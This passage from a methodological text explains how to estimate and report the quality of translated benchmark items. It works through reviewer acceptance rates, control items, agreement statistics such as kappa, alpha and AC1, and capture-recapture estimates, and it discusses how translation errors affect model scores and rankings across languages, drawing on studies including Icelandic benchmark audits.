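If automatic checks have already picked out suspicious items, the builder has to keep those apart from the random sample. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and reviewers read all 200 that the checks flagged, of which 120 pass. They also read 100 random items from the other 1,800, and 95 pass. Pooling the 300 reviewed items gives an acceptance rate of 72%, which is much too low, because most of them were chosen for looking bad. Weighting each group by its real size gives the right estimate:

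(200 × 0.60 + 1,800 × 0.95) / 2,000 = 91.5%

### Who judges, and how many

When each language has only one reviewer, as in the child-safety benchmark, the acceptance rate depends heavily on how strict that person is. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling items, so it can be narrow even if the reviewer accepted every translation without reading it.

Kumar and colleagues spread the work among many more people. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each person ten items, so the 50 items in a language required 15 places for raters. No single strict or careless person could move the result far. But someone who reads only ten translations has little chance to develop a steady standard, and ten ratings are too few to show who was careless.

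Crowd workers' backgrounds are also harder to verify. The filter admitted people who listed the target language as their first, main or simply a fluent language. Only 191 people filled the 240 places, so some judged more than one target language, and few people are native speakers of two languages besides English. A short qualifying test with known faults, such as a changed unit or a wrong technical term, would show who can do the job.

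*BenchMAX* had three native speakers correct every item in almost all of its tasks. A fourth person then had to choose the best version, but often preferred whichever came first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the three versions were all so good that they differed little in quality. The fourth person may also have been saving effort, and the choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

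The researchers decided that correcting for the effect of screen position would cost too much, since three versions can appear in six orders, and they let GPT-4o-mini choose instead. But showing each item once, in a random order, would require no extra reviews. Chance could still affect individual choices, but screen position wouldn't systematically favour any editor's versions.

The three editors weren't fully independent either. A language model scored their corrections and explained the errors, and items with low scores went back to them, in at least three rounds. This probably improved the translations, but it also pushed all three editors towards corrections that the same model scored highly, so their final versions can't show how far they would have agreed without this feedback.

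### Control items

Benchmark builders can find out how strict reviewers are by giving them translations of known quality. Chua and colleagues had reviewers rate 200 machine translations per language on a scale of 1 to 5, along with the 20 reference translations that the language professionals had chosen or written.

| Language | Reviewers | Machine translations | Reference translations | Difference |
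|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 3.83 | 4.07 | −0.24 |
| Malay | 2 | 4.09 | 4.08 | +0.01 |
| Tamil | 2 | 2.49 | 3.30 | −0.81 |

The machine translations into Tamil scored 1.34 points below the Chinese ones, but the Tamil references, which professionals had approved, also scored 0.77 points below the Chinese references. More than half of the gap therefore also appears between translations that should be good, and the two Tamil reviewers may simply have been strict. Without the references, the whole gap would have looked like a problem with the machine translations.

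The reviewers' low ratings may also have been justified. Singlish contains many words from Hokkien and Malay that have no Tamil equivalent, so even the best available translation may be poor. The professionals had picked nine of the 20 Tamil references from the models' output, so the references aren't a purely human standard. To separate the two explanations, the same reviewers could rate professional Tamil translations of ordinary English text. If these also got about 3.3, the reviewers would be strict, and if they got more than 4, the difficulty would lie in the Singlish.

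The remaining difference of 0.81 is probably real. Twenty references give only a rough average, but if single ratings typically vary by about one point, the margin of error for the difference is just under half a point. The people who rated both judged the machine translations into Tamil to be worse than the references.

Deliberately damaged translations can be included as control items to show whether reviewers are paying attention, because people get used to clicking "yes" when almost every translation is acceptable. *FrameBench* had a similar problem. Every pair of sentences in the real test has exactly one right answer, and annotators might have come to expect that, so Yano and Sasano mixed in pairs where both sentences were right and pairs where neither was.

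With both kinds of control item, a builder can correct the acceptance rate for reviewers' mistakes. Let r be the share of ordinary items that reviewers reject, d the share of damaged items they reject and g the share of good items they reject. The estimated share of faulty items is

(r − g) / (d − g)

If reviewers reject 10% of ordinary items, 80% of deliberately damaged control items and 4% of good control items, about 8% of the ordinary items are faulty ((0.10 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04)). Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. When they are, reviewers catch less than 80% of the real faults, and the true share of faulty items is higher than 8%. The control items should look like the others, and the builder has to leave them out of the ordinary acceptance rate.

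### Editing as a hidden judgement

Some builders ask people to correct translations instead of judging them. An edit implies that the editor found something wrong, but the share of unedited items isn't an acceptance rate, because some editors may change more than others. In Global-MMLU, annotators saw each English question beside the Google translation and changed whatever didn't capture the intent of the original. Volunteers edited 17.7% of the samples in their languages, less than half the professionals' 38.5%.

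Singh and colleagues attribute the gap in edits between volunteers and professionals to differences in time and resources, and warn against reading it as a difference in translation quality. The volunteers edited less, but their languages include Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu, and it is hard to believe that Google Translate is twice as reliable in Amharic as in French, which the professionals edited.

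The two groups also had somewhat different tasks. The professionals checked fluency and cultural appropriateness, while the volunteers concentrated on fluency and poor translations. The edit count doesn't show whether a volunteer left an item unchanged because it was good or because they had no time to read it closely.

The paper's overall edit rate of 36.9% is also puzzling. Volunteers handled 11 of the 15 languages, so the overall rate should be about 23% if every language had about the same number of samples. The separate figures for the two groups are safer to cite.

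Edits can also make a translation seem worse than it is, since an editor may replace a good word with one they prefer. *BenchMAX* has no acceptance rate because its annotators corrected the translations rather than judging whether they were acceptable. The corrected text is still useful, though it may raise model scores only slightly. On science questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 35.8% with the finished version and 35.1% with an unedited GPT-4o-mini translation, while Qwen2.5 72B averaged 39.4% and 37.8% respectively.

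A benchmark builder who wants both corrections and an acceptance rate can get them from the same editors. Before changing an item, the editor records whether it could be used as it stands, and afterwards marks each change as necessary or optional. The software should also record when an editor has read an item and left it unchanged.

### Comparing rates between languages

Each language has its own judges, so a difference between two acceptance rates may come from how strict the judges are. In the *PolyGuard* review, Hindi translations averaged 84.7 out of 100 and Japanese ones 76.4. Separate groups of raters gave those scores, so the scores alone do not show whether the Japanese translations were worse or their raters stricter. The comparison of labels also puts Japanese last, and it is more convincing because the same people judged both versions of each text.

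The difference between a group's ratings of the machine translation and the reference is generally easier to compare across languages than the ratings themselves. If a strict group takes half a point off everything, the difference stays the same. Near the top of the scale, the difference can disappear because a lenient group may give both the highest rating. The comparison also requires references of similar quality in every language, which was doubtful for Tamil.

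Reviewers who know two of the target languages can help to compare how strict each language's reviewers are. Suppose five people judge both the Czech and the Polish translations. If the Czech and Polish groups are equally strict relative to those five on the items they share, a higher acceptance rate in Polish is more likely to reflect a real difference in translation quality. This is practical for neighbouring languages but not for, say, Telugu and Swahili.

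In the child-safety benchmark, models' replies were significantly worse in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. The Urdu reviewer gave 98% of the Urdu translations the top rating, compared with 90% for the Mandarin reviewer. These ratings suggest that the problem was in the models rather than the translations. But only one person rated the Urdu translations, and if that person was much more lenient than the Mandarin reviewer, poor translation could still be part of the explanation. Having a second Urdu speaker read the same 100 prompts would have been an easy way to check.

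## Calculating and reading acceptance rates and agreement

A second annotator shows how far an acceptance rate depends on one person's judgement. Two people who read the same translations rarely reject exactly the same ones, so the builder has to decide how to combine their judgements and how to measure their agreement. Suppose two native speakers, A and B, each judge the same 200 items, drawn at random from a benchmark:

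| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| A rejects | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

A benchmark builder can use this one table to correctly report an acceptance rate of 90%, 94% or 98%, and an agreement figure of .29, .91 or .92.

### Three acceptance rates

If both annotators must accept an item, 180 of the 200 pass, or 90%. If one acceptance is enough, 196 pass, or 98%. The builder can also count judgements instead of items. A and B made 400 judgements, and 376 of them (94%) were acceptances.

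The choice of rule affects the result more than sampling error does here. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 85.1% to 93.4% under the strict rule and 95.0% to 99.2% under the lenient one, so the intervals don't overlap.

The strict rule also gets stricter with each added annotator. If each annotator accepts 94% of items and their rejections are unrelated, 88% of items will pass two annotators, 83% will pass three and 73% will pass five. A majority of three would accept 99%. The share of accepting judgements stays at 94% however many people take part, which makes it the best of these figures for comparing benchmarks. The strict rule is usually better for deciding which items to keep, even though it holds back more items. Here it holds back only 20, while the lenient rule would keep 16 that a native speaker considered unusable.

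### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of identical judgements, is (180 + 4) / 200 = .92. Chance-corrected measures try to discount the agreement that two people would reach without reading the text. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the general form of the kappa measures:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance.

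*Cohen's kappa*, for two annotators, calculates Pe from each person's own acceptance rate. Both accept 94% and reject 6%, so by chance they would both accept .94 × .94 = .8836 of the items and both reject .06 × .06 = .0036. Adding these gives Pe = .8872, and

κ = (.92 − .8872) / (1 − .8872) = .0328 / .1128 = .29

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more annotators by counting pairs of people who agree. If J annotators judge an item and x of them choose a given answer, the share of agreeing pairs for that item is

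(sum of x² over the answers − J) / (J × (J − 1))

When three annotators split two to one, agreement on the item is (4 + 1 − 3) / 6 = 1/3, because one of the three pairs agrees. Po is the average over all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all judgements. In the example, Pe is again .94² + .06² = .8872, so Fleiss' kappa is also .29.

The two kappas differ when one annotator is stricter. Suppose A rejects 18 items and B only six, with the same four in common. Fleiss' kappa stays at .29, but Cohen's rises to .30, even though A now rejects three times as many items as B. This is because, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) explains, Cohen's formula allows the annotators to have different acceptance rates, while the two-person form of Fleiss' kappa, known as Scott's pi, assumes that they share one. Neither kappa shows the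 difference in strictness, so a report also needs each annotator's acceptance rate.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed share of disagreements, 16 / 200 = .08. De is the share to expect if all 400 judgements went into a bag and came out in random pairs. With 376 acceptances and 24 rejections,

De = (2 × 376 × 24) / (400 × 399) = .1131

so α = 1 − .08 / .1131 = .29.

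*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two possible answers it is

Pe = 2 × π × (1 − π)

where π is the average acceptance rate. Here Pe = 2 × .94 × .06 = .1128, and

AC1 = (.92 − .1128) / (1 − .1128) = .8072 / .8872 = .91

The chance terms of kappa and AC1, .8872 and .1128, add up to exactly 1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that when both annotators accept equally often, AC1 uses the expected rate of disagreement where kappa uses the expected rate of agreement. The two measures coincide when half of the judgements are acceptances and move apart as the share approaches 0% or 100%. Geijer and colleagues also describe which data each measure suits:

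| Measure | Annotators | Answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered, or ordered with weights | .29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number for every item | Unordered | .29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, gaps allowed | Any scale | .29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered (AC2 for ordered) | .91 |

Alpha is the most practical of these when reviewers judge different numbers of items or use a scale such as "good, flawed, unusable". On such a scale, it can give less weight to a disagreement between neighbouring levels than to one between the two ends.

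All four measures assume that an annotator gives one answer per item. If annotators can tick several faults, such as "changed meaning" and "unnatural wording", a builder can use the measure that Moons and Vandervieren propose. The builder calculates Po and Pe for each fault, then divides the sum of the (Po − Pe) values by the sum of the (1 − Pe) values. A fault that nobody ever ticks doesn't affect the result. Neither does a fault that everybody ticks for every item, even though the annotators agree completely on it. Moons and Vandervieren therefore advise calculating a kappa for each fault as well.

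### Why kappa falls when nearly everything passes

If A and B had each accepted 94% of the items at random, they would have agreed on about 177 of the 200, leaving about 23 on which they could improve on chance. They actually agreed on 184, about seven more than expected by chance. Kappa is the seven divided by the 23, which gives .29 when calculated from the unrounded figures. When annotators reject few items, chance agreement is high, so even a few disagreements can make kappa low.

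The same two annotators could get a much higher kappa on a different sample. Suppose five of the 200 items are faulty, and each annotator independently rejects 86% of faulty items and 4% of good ones. On average, this produces almost exactly the table above. If they judged 200 items with the same accuracy, but half the items were faulty, raw agreement would fall from .92 to .84 while kappa would rise from .29 to .68. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

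With so few rejections, kappa is also imprecise. A standard formula for large samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about .04 to .54. If A and B had shared six of their 12 rejections instead of four, kappa would have been .47.

### The dispute over low kappa

Statisticians disagree about whether a low kappa alongside high raw agreement shows a flaw in the measure. Moons and Vandervieren name Feinstein, Cicchetti and Gwet among the critics. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the judgements, as if every one had been a guess. A probably accepted most of those 188 items because they were acceptable, so it seems wrong to treat those acceptances as luck. Gwet also argues that chance agreement should never exceed .5, whereas kappa's chance term can rise to nearly 1.

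In a psychiatric example from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-authored, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of one personality disorder. Their kappas were .565, .600, .737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were .757, .840, .820 and 1.000. The paper favours AC1 because its values are closer to the raw agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favour AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, and describe kappa's estimates in such cases as biased.

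The statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues take the opposite view. Moons and Vandervieren report their argument that no measure can easily reach high reliability when the cases are nearly all alike. Reliability here means the ability to tell one case from another. If nearly all the translations are good, there is little to tell apart, and a low kappa correctly indicates that the judgements don't separate good items from bad ones very well.

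The agreement on rejections alone makes this easier to see. A and B made 24 rejections between them, and eight of those (four each) concerned items that the other also rejected:

(2 × 4) / (12 + 12) = .33

When one annotator rejects an item, the other also rejects it only a third of the time. The same calculation for acceptances gives 360 / 376 = .96. An annotator who rejected 6% of items at random would match 6% of the other's rejections. Correcting .33 for this gives (.33 − .06) / (1 − .06) = .29, the same value as kappa. When both annotators reject equally often, kappa is the agreement on rejections after correction for chance.

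A builder who wants to find faulty items has good reason to prefer kappa or alpha to AC1. Suppose another annotator replaces B and accepts all 200 items without reading them. Raw agreement with A and AC1 both rise to .94, while kappa drops to 0. Raw agreement and AC1 can't be the main evidence that the review worked, because they can improve when an annotator stops reading.

Still, the critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove the annotators were careless. The pair who reject 86% of faulty items and only 4% of good ones are doing well, yet they have a kappa of .29. A and B also share more rejections than chance would explain, since two people who each rejected 12 items at random would share four or more only about three times in a thousand.

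When annotators reject almost nothing, neither raw agreement nor kappa is informative. In *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), three native speakers per language judged 100 machine-generated summaries in each of ten languages, including whether each summary contained anything offensive. Some kappas were 0 because almost all the judgements were the same, but pairs of annotators had high F1 scores. *METAL* treats this as evidence of high reliability, which goes too far. If one annotator reports a single offensive summary in 100 and another reports none, they agree on 99% and have a kappa of 0, but neither figure shows whether they would recognise an offensive summary. To test this, a benchmark builder can give both annotators a set of control items, half of them deliberately damaged, and calculate kappa on that set.

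Verbal labels don't settle the dispute either. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from .21 to .40 are "fair" and values above .80 are "almost perfect", so agreement in the example would be fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1, although *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies it to both measures.

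### Estimating the share of faulty items

Agreement figures describe the annotators, but a benchmark builder mostly wants to know how many items are faulty. Counting only the items both annotators rejected gives 4 of 200, or 2%, while counting all items that at least one rejected gives 20 of 200, or 10%. Both figures leave out faults that neither annotator noticed.

Biologists have a method called *capture–recapture* for counting animals they can't see. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, they conclude that the first catch contained a third of all the fish in the lake. Here, B rejected four of the 12 items that A rejected. If B notices a third of A's faults, B probably notices a third of all faults, and B's 12 rejections then point to 36 faulty items:

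(12 × 12) / 4 = 36

That is 18% of the sample. A and B together found 20 of these 36 items and missed 16. The estimate depends heavily on the small overlap. With three shared rejections it would be 48 items, and with five, 29. A common correction for small numbers, (13 × 13) / 5 − 1, gives 33 instead of 36.

Capture–recapture assumes that every rejected item is faulty. If some rejections are mistakes or matters of taste, the estimate of 36 is too high. It also assumes that the annotators notice faults independently. If A and B notice different kinds of fault, they will share few rejections and the estimate will again be too high. If some faults are obvious and others are hard to see, both annotators will find the obvious ones and the estimate will be too low.

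The true share of items with translation errors could lie outside the range of 2% to 18%. It may be below 2% if A and B both dislike a word that other speakers find normal, or above 18% if neither saw the English, since both would miss fluent mistranslations. The width of the range matters because errors in 18% of the items could account for about nine times as much of a cross-language gap as errors in 2%.

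The table can't show which figure is closer. It would look the same with five faulty items and two accurate annotators as with 36 faulty items and two annotators who each notice only a third of them but never reject a good one. Of the 16 items that only one annotator rejected, about one is faulty in the first case and all 16 are in the second. A third reviewer can therefore narrow the range considerably by checking these 16 items and the four joint rejections against the English. Suppose this reviewer confirms three of the joint rejections and four of each annotator's other eight. A and B then found seven real faults each, three of them in common, and the estimate falls to (7 × 7) / 3, or about 16 items (8%).

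### Icelandic benchmarks

Annotators can agree closely that a translation is poor, and the verdict on a test can be clear even when their agreement is low. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples of 12 Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, gave each item one of three labels: "valid" if it had no errors, "flawed" if it had errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and the worst label if it was incorrect, severely flawed or poorly machine-translated. The table gives alpha, calculated for an ordered scale, for five of the tests.

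| Test | Translation | Items judged | Result | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine | 250 | No valid item | .22 (.12 to .32) |
| MMLU | Machine | 28 | Under 10% valid | .31 (.01 to .62) |
| ARC, version used by EuroEval | Machine | 112 | 20% valid | .39 (.28 to .51) |
| ARC, version used by Miðeind | Machine | 112 | 55% valid | .61 (.50 to .72) |
| WinoGrande | Human, localised | 109 | No severely flawed item | .54 (.36 to .72) |

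HellaSwag has the lowest alpha of the 12 tests, but its acceptance rate is not in doubt, because none of the three annotators called any item valid. They disagreed only on whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Most items got the worse label, so alpha was low for the same reason as in the 200-item example, except that here nearly all the judgements were at the bad end of the scale.

If the two lower labels are merged into "not valid", the annotators agree on all 250 items. Kappa and alpha are then undefined, because without variation both formulas divide zero by zero. Since the random sample of 250 contained no valid items, at most about 1.2% of the whole set is valid, at 95% confidence and by these annotators' standards. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding the test.

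The alpha of .39 for one of the ARC translations has a different cause. Its labels were spread fairly evenly, with 20% valid, 43% flawed and 37% severely flawed. The annotators probably drew the line between flawed and severely flawed in different places, which the paper names as a limitation. Readers couldn't tell these two situations apart from the alphas alone (.22 and .39), so papers should also report the share of each label.

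Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both ARC versions and the same people judged them, so differences in strictness are unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 55%. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, uses a version in which the model also replaced most English names with Icelandic ones. In a question about the inventor of pasteurisation, it wrongly changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson. In the other version, from the European leaderboard EuroEval, one question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" 399 times in a row.

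The samples also include tests supposedly translated by people. Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, did surprisingly badly, although its makers describe the translation as entirely human. In one item, all the answer options are countries or other political units, and the correct one is Turkey. The Icelandic version translates this as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

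These acceptance rates are strict, since a single spelling mistake made an item "flawed", and a model could still answer many such items correctly. The annotators also knew which tests were machine-translated and were writing a paper about flawed benchmarks, and they acknowledge both as possible sources of bias. Mixing in some unlabelled human-translated items would have shown how much this affected their judgements. The small samples also call for caution. A grammar test in the same study has the highest alpha, .74, but with only 20 items its interval runs from .14 to 1.

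### How much agreement is usual

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, annotators decided whether translated film dialogue met specific requirements, such as using a polite form of address. Three people judged each shared item.

| Language | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.0% | .093 |
| Bengali | 68.6% | .125 |
| Korean | 77.2% | .280 |

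The large share of "yes" answers only partly explains these low kappas, because raw agreement is also low. Two annotators disagreed on 23% to 31% of the items here, but on only 8% in the 200-item example. Even AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa when most answers are "yes", would be only about .5 to .7. When one Indonesian annotator answered "no", a second did the same about 28% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance.

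The design may explain some of this. The annotators saw the translation and the list of requirements but not the original, and some requirements were impossible to judge without it. They marked 8% to 17% of their answers as unsure, depending on the language. In three of the study's four languages, those answers matched a language model's judgements much less often than the other answers did. An "unsure" option therefore helps to find items that need another look. Leaving out the unsure answers will usually raise the agreement figure, so the builder has to report how they were counted.

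Professionals who assess translations don't always agree much better. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated agreement between experts who marked errors in English-to-German translations from the 2020 and 2021 WMT competitions. Cohen's kappa was .21 and .23 for whole segments of text, and alpha was .46 and .50 for the marked words. Across their own eight tasks, kappa averaged .32, ranging from .23 for Hindi into Chinese to .54 for English into Chinese, and alpha averaged .56. They credit their higher figures to a two-round process in which new experts revised the first annotators' marks. If the figures come from the revised marks, they overstate how much people would agree independently.

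Agreement was also low on the seemingly easier task of choosing the better of two translations. Six experts compared 40 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, with one translation in each pair by a professional and the other by GPT-4. On average, any two experts chose the same winner 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both translations were presumably good, so there was again little to distinguish them.

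A kappa of .2 to .3 is common in translation assessment, but it is not a good target for benchmark checks, because marking every error in a text is harder than deciding whether a test question is usable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* reports a mean kappa of .725, so much higher agreement is possible when annotators check translated test material.

### Agreement on meaning and on naturalness

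People tend to agree more about whether a translation has the right meaning than about whether it sounds natural. In *CoPiT* (Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang, 2026), six people per language rated translations from Mongolian by 14 systems for meaning and fluency, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Translation into | Alpha for meaning | Alpha for fluency |
|---|---|---|
| English | .63 | .26 |
| Korean | .64 | .27 |
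| Russian | .62 | .64 |

The paper attributes the low figures for English and Korean to differences in how people use the scale, and notes that 73% to 81% of paired fluency ratings were equal or one level apart. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two people rating at random on five levels would be that close 52% of the time.

The evidence is also limited because the translations cover only 12 source sentences and the annotators, all native speakers of Mongolian, judged naturalness in a language they had learned later. Native speakers of the target language might agree more. The Russian result also shows that agreement on fluency isn't always lower.

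In the study by Hada and colleagues, trained native speakers judged whether a summary was acceptable in their language, including whether it read like a translation. Apart from the zeros, their kappas on this question were above .6. But the researchers reviewed samples of the work, gave feedback and had ambiguous cases judged again, all of which raise agreement. The evidence from the conversation study is mixed. People and a language model agreed more on meaning than on tone or social fit in Bengali (84% against 70%) and Indonesian (76% against 67% to 69%), about equally on all three in Arabic, and most on social fit in Korean.

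Annotators will probably disagree more about naturalness than about meaning unless they have trained on shared examples. If the builder asks about meaning and wording separately, disagreements about style won't hide good agreement about meaning, and the builder can act on a rejection for meaning even when opinions about style vary too much to use.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts, since readers can calculate every measure in this section from the four numbers 180, 8, 8 and 4. With more annotators or a longer scale, the builder can publish the individual judgements, with codes in place of names. For each language, and separately for meaning and naturalness, a report should also contain:

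- the acceptance rate, with the rule for combining judgements, the number of annotators and a confidence interval
- each annotator's own acceptance rate
- the raw agreement, and at least one chance-corrected measure by its full name, with an interval
- the agreement on rejections
- a low and a high estimate of the share of faulty items, with the assumptions behind them
- how the calculation treated "unsure" answers, and whether it used the judgements made before any discussion.

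Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more agreement measures, which should point in the same direction. When kappa and AC1 don't, as in the 200-item example, the counts explain why. A builder who publishes AC1 should therefore always put kappa or alpha beside it. For the example, a sufficient statement would be:

Two native speakers independently judged 200 randomly chosen items, and each accepted 94%. Both accepted 90% of the items (95% interval 85% to 93%). They agreed on 92% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of .29 (.04 to .54), but each rejected only a third of the items the other rejected. Counting only the items both rejected gives a 2% share of faulty items. The capture–recapture estimate is 18%, assuming the annotators noticed faults independently and rejected no good items.

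## What translation errors do to comparisons between languages

A benchmark with faults in 18% of its items may be much worse than one with faults in 2%, but only if the faults change models' answers. Many don't. For example, if a translation confuses elves with goblins in a question about a shop's wage bill, a model can still work out the answer. To find out how much a typical fault affects results, researchers have to compare models' answers on translations with and without errors.

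### The cost of a flagged error

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors*, Thellmann and colleagues studied 651 translations of MMLU, ARC and GSM8K items from EU20. Eight models answered the MMLU and ARC items and seven answered the GSM8K items, which gave 4,993 answers. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL marked the translation errors.

Simply comparing flagged translations with the rest would be misleading if the flagged ones belong to harder questions. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a correct answer:

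Pr(y = 1) = σ(β_T × T + β_S × S + β_EN × y_EN + C)

Here y is 1 if a model answers the translated item correctly, T is 1 if the translation has at least one flagged error, and S is 1 if the English original has a flagged fault. C stands for a separate constant for each language, test and model, so that low scores caused by a weak model or a difficult language aren't attributed to errors. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability.

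The term y_EN is 1 if the same model solved the item in English. If a model fails a hard physics question in both English and Danish, and the Danish version contains an error, a regression without y_EN would count the failure as evidence against the translation. Including y_EN means the regression mainly compares flagged and unflagged translations of items on which the models did equally well in English.

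With GPT-5.2's flags, β_T is −.41, so a translation error multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds. A 60% chance of a correct answer falls to about 50%, and a 90% chance falls to about 86%. The average drop over all the answers is 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.6).

| Who flagged the errors | Drop, all items | Drop, items solved in English |
|---|---|---|
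| Llama 4 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Mistral Large | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The drops are larger in the last column because a model that fails an item in English will usually fail the translated item too, whether or not the translation contains an error. All the intervals exclude zero except the one for xCOMET-XXL on all items, which just reaches zero.

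GPT-5.2's flags cover 63% of the translated answers, so the overall loss is about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. The models got 73.0% of the answers right in English and 58.9% in translation. Translation errors would therefore explain about 30% of the 14-point gap.

A second calculation in the paper gives a smaller share. It uses the regression to predict each model's score if no translation had errors. With GPT-5.2's flags, the predicted scores rise by only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the confidence intervals include zero. The paper doesn't explain why this is about half of 4.3, although both figures are meant to measure the same loss. The predicted rise is 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral Large's flags and 1.1 to 1.4 with Llama 4's. Depending on the flags and the method, errors explain somewhere between a tenth and a third of the gap.

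### Whether the errors cause the drop

The data are correlational, and flagged items may be harder for other reasons, most obviously length. Long items have more room for errors, and they may also be harder for a model in a language it handles less well. A model that is good at English could solve a long item in English and fail it in Estonian even when the translation is correct. The constants in the regression allow for differences between tests, but not between long and short items in the same test. If length matters in this way, a translation error lowers scores by less than the table suggests.

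Inaccurate flags probably have the opposite effect. When an annotator misses errors, some bad translations end up in the group without flags, which shrinks the difference between the groups. On a smaller sample, the five automatic annotators barely agreed on which items had errors, yet they all lead to similar estimates here. Perhaps each found a different part of the real errors, or their flags may partly reflect something else, such as length. The researchers could test for the effect of length by adding it to the regression.

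The regression also treats an awkward phrase and a reversed meaning alike. An average drop of 6.8 points could mean that one in 15 flagged errors causes a wrong answer and the other 14 are harmless.

Repairing a translation gives better evidence that translation errors affect scores, because the underlying question stays the same. When Yukhymenko and colleagues replaced older translations, scores rose by an average of 0.9 to 3.4 points, depending on the test. GPT-5 gained 8.4 points in French when Peter and colleagues corrected the MGSM questions.

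*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, automatically classified the causes of failure in tasks that agents never solved in the target language. It attributed the failure to the translation in 59% of cases where the agents solved the task in English, 16% where they solved it in English only some of the time, and 10% where they failed in English too. People checked 140 of the classifications in seven languages and agreed with 91%.

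Translation defects made 6.4% of task-language combinations unsolvable. The paper concludes that the cross-language gap mostly reflects the agents' real ability. That is plausible if the gap is much larger than 6.4 points, though the 6.4% excludes defects that make a task harder but not impossible. The 59% also means that when an agent solves a task in English but never in translation, the cause is more likely to be the translation than the agent's ability.

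*XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic tasks, uses back-translation to test whether translation errors explain its score gaps between languages. Its researchers translated task templates from the languages with the worst results back into English, then compared two Gemini models' scores on these with their scores on the original English. If the first translation had lost information, the models should also do worse on the back-translated English. The paper concludes that translation errors don't explain the gaps. However, back-translation can miss errors because the second translation may repair them.

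### Comparing models in the same language

Even if errors lower every score, they may leave the order of the models unchanged. Suppose that a share f of the items is faulty. A model solves a share a of the sound items and a share g of the faulty ones, so its score is

(1 − f) × a + f × g

If a fraction f of the items is faulty and two models do equally badly on those items, the difference between their overall scores is (1 − f) times the difference on the sound items. With 18% of the items faulty, a model that solves 80% of the sound items beats one that solves 70% by 8.2 points instead of 10.

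In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested 11 models on 250 short-answer English questions translated into 30 languages, once by people and once by Google Translate. All the models scored lower on average on the machine translations, by up to 5.8 points, but their ranking was almost the same (rank correlation .97). The only changes were three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores had not differed significantly.

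Thellmann and colleagues report an even higher correlation, above .999, between the models' actual ranking and the one their regression predicts for error-free translations. This is weaker evidence, because the regression has one β_T for all the models. It assumes that an error reduces every model's odds by the same factor, so removing the errors can hardly change the order. Testing this assumption would require a separate β_T for each model.

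In some cases they don't share it. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, compared human and machine translations of four tests, using older models. One test, XStoryCloze, asks for the more likely ending of a short story. Averaged over its ten languages, the machine translation cost XLM-R 0.1 points, BLOOMz 1.1 points and Aya-101 4.7 points. In Basque, this changed the order:

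| Model | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz | 84% | 78% |
| Aya-101 | 83% | 75% |
| XLM-R | 79% | 79% |

XLM-R moves from last place to first. The researchers had trained XLM-R on English examples of the task but gave the other two models only instructions, which may be why the translation affected them differently. A ranking within one language is therefore most reliable when all the models are tested in the same way and their scores aren't close.

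### Comparing languages

For a comparison between languages, it isn't enough that all models suffer the same penalty. If the English items are sound, the cross-language gap is

(a in English − a in language X) + f × (a in language X − g)

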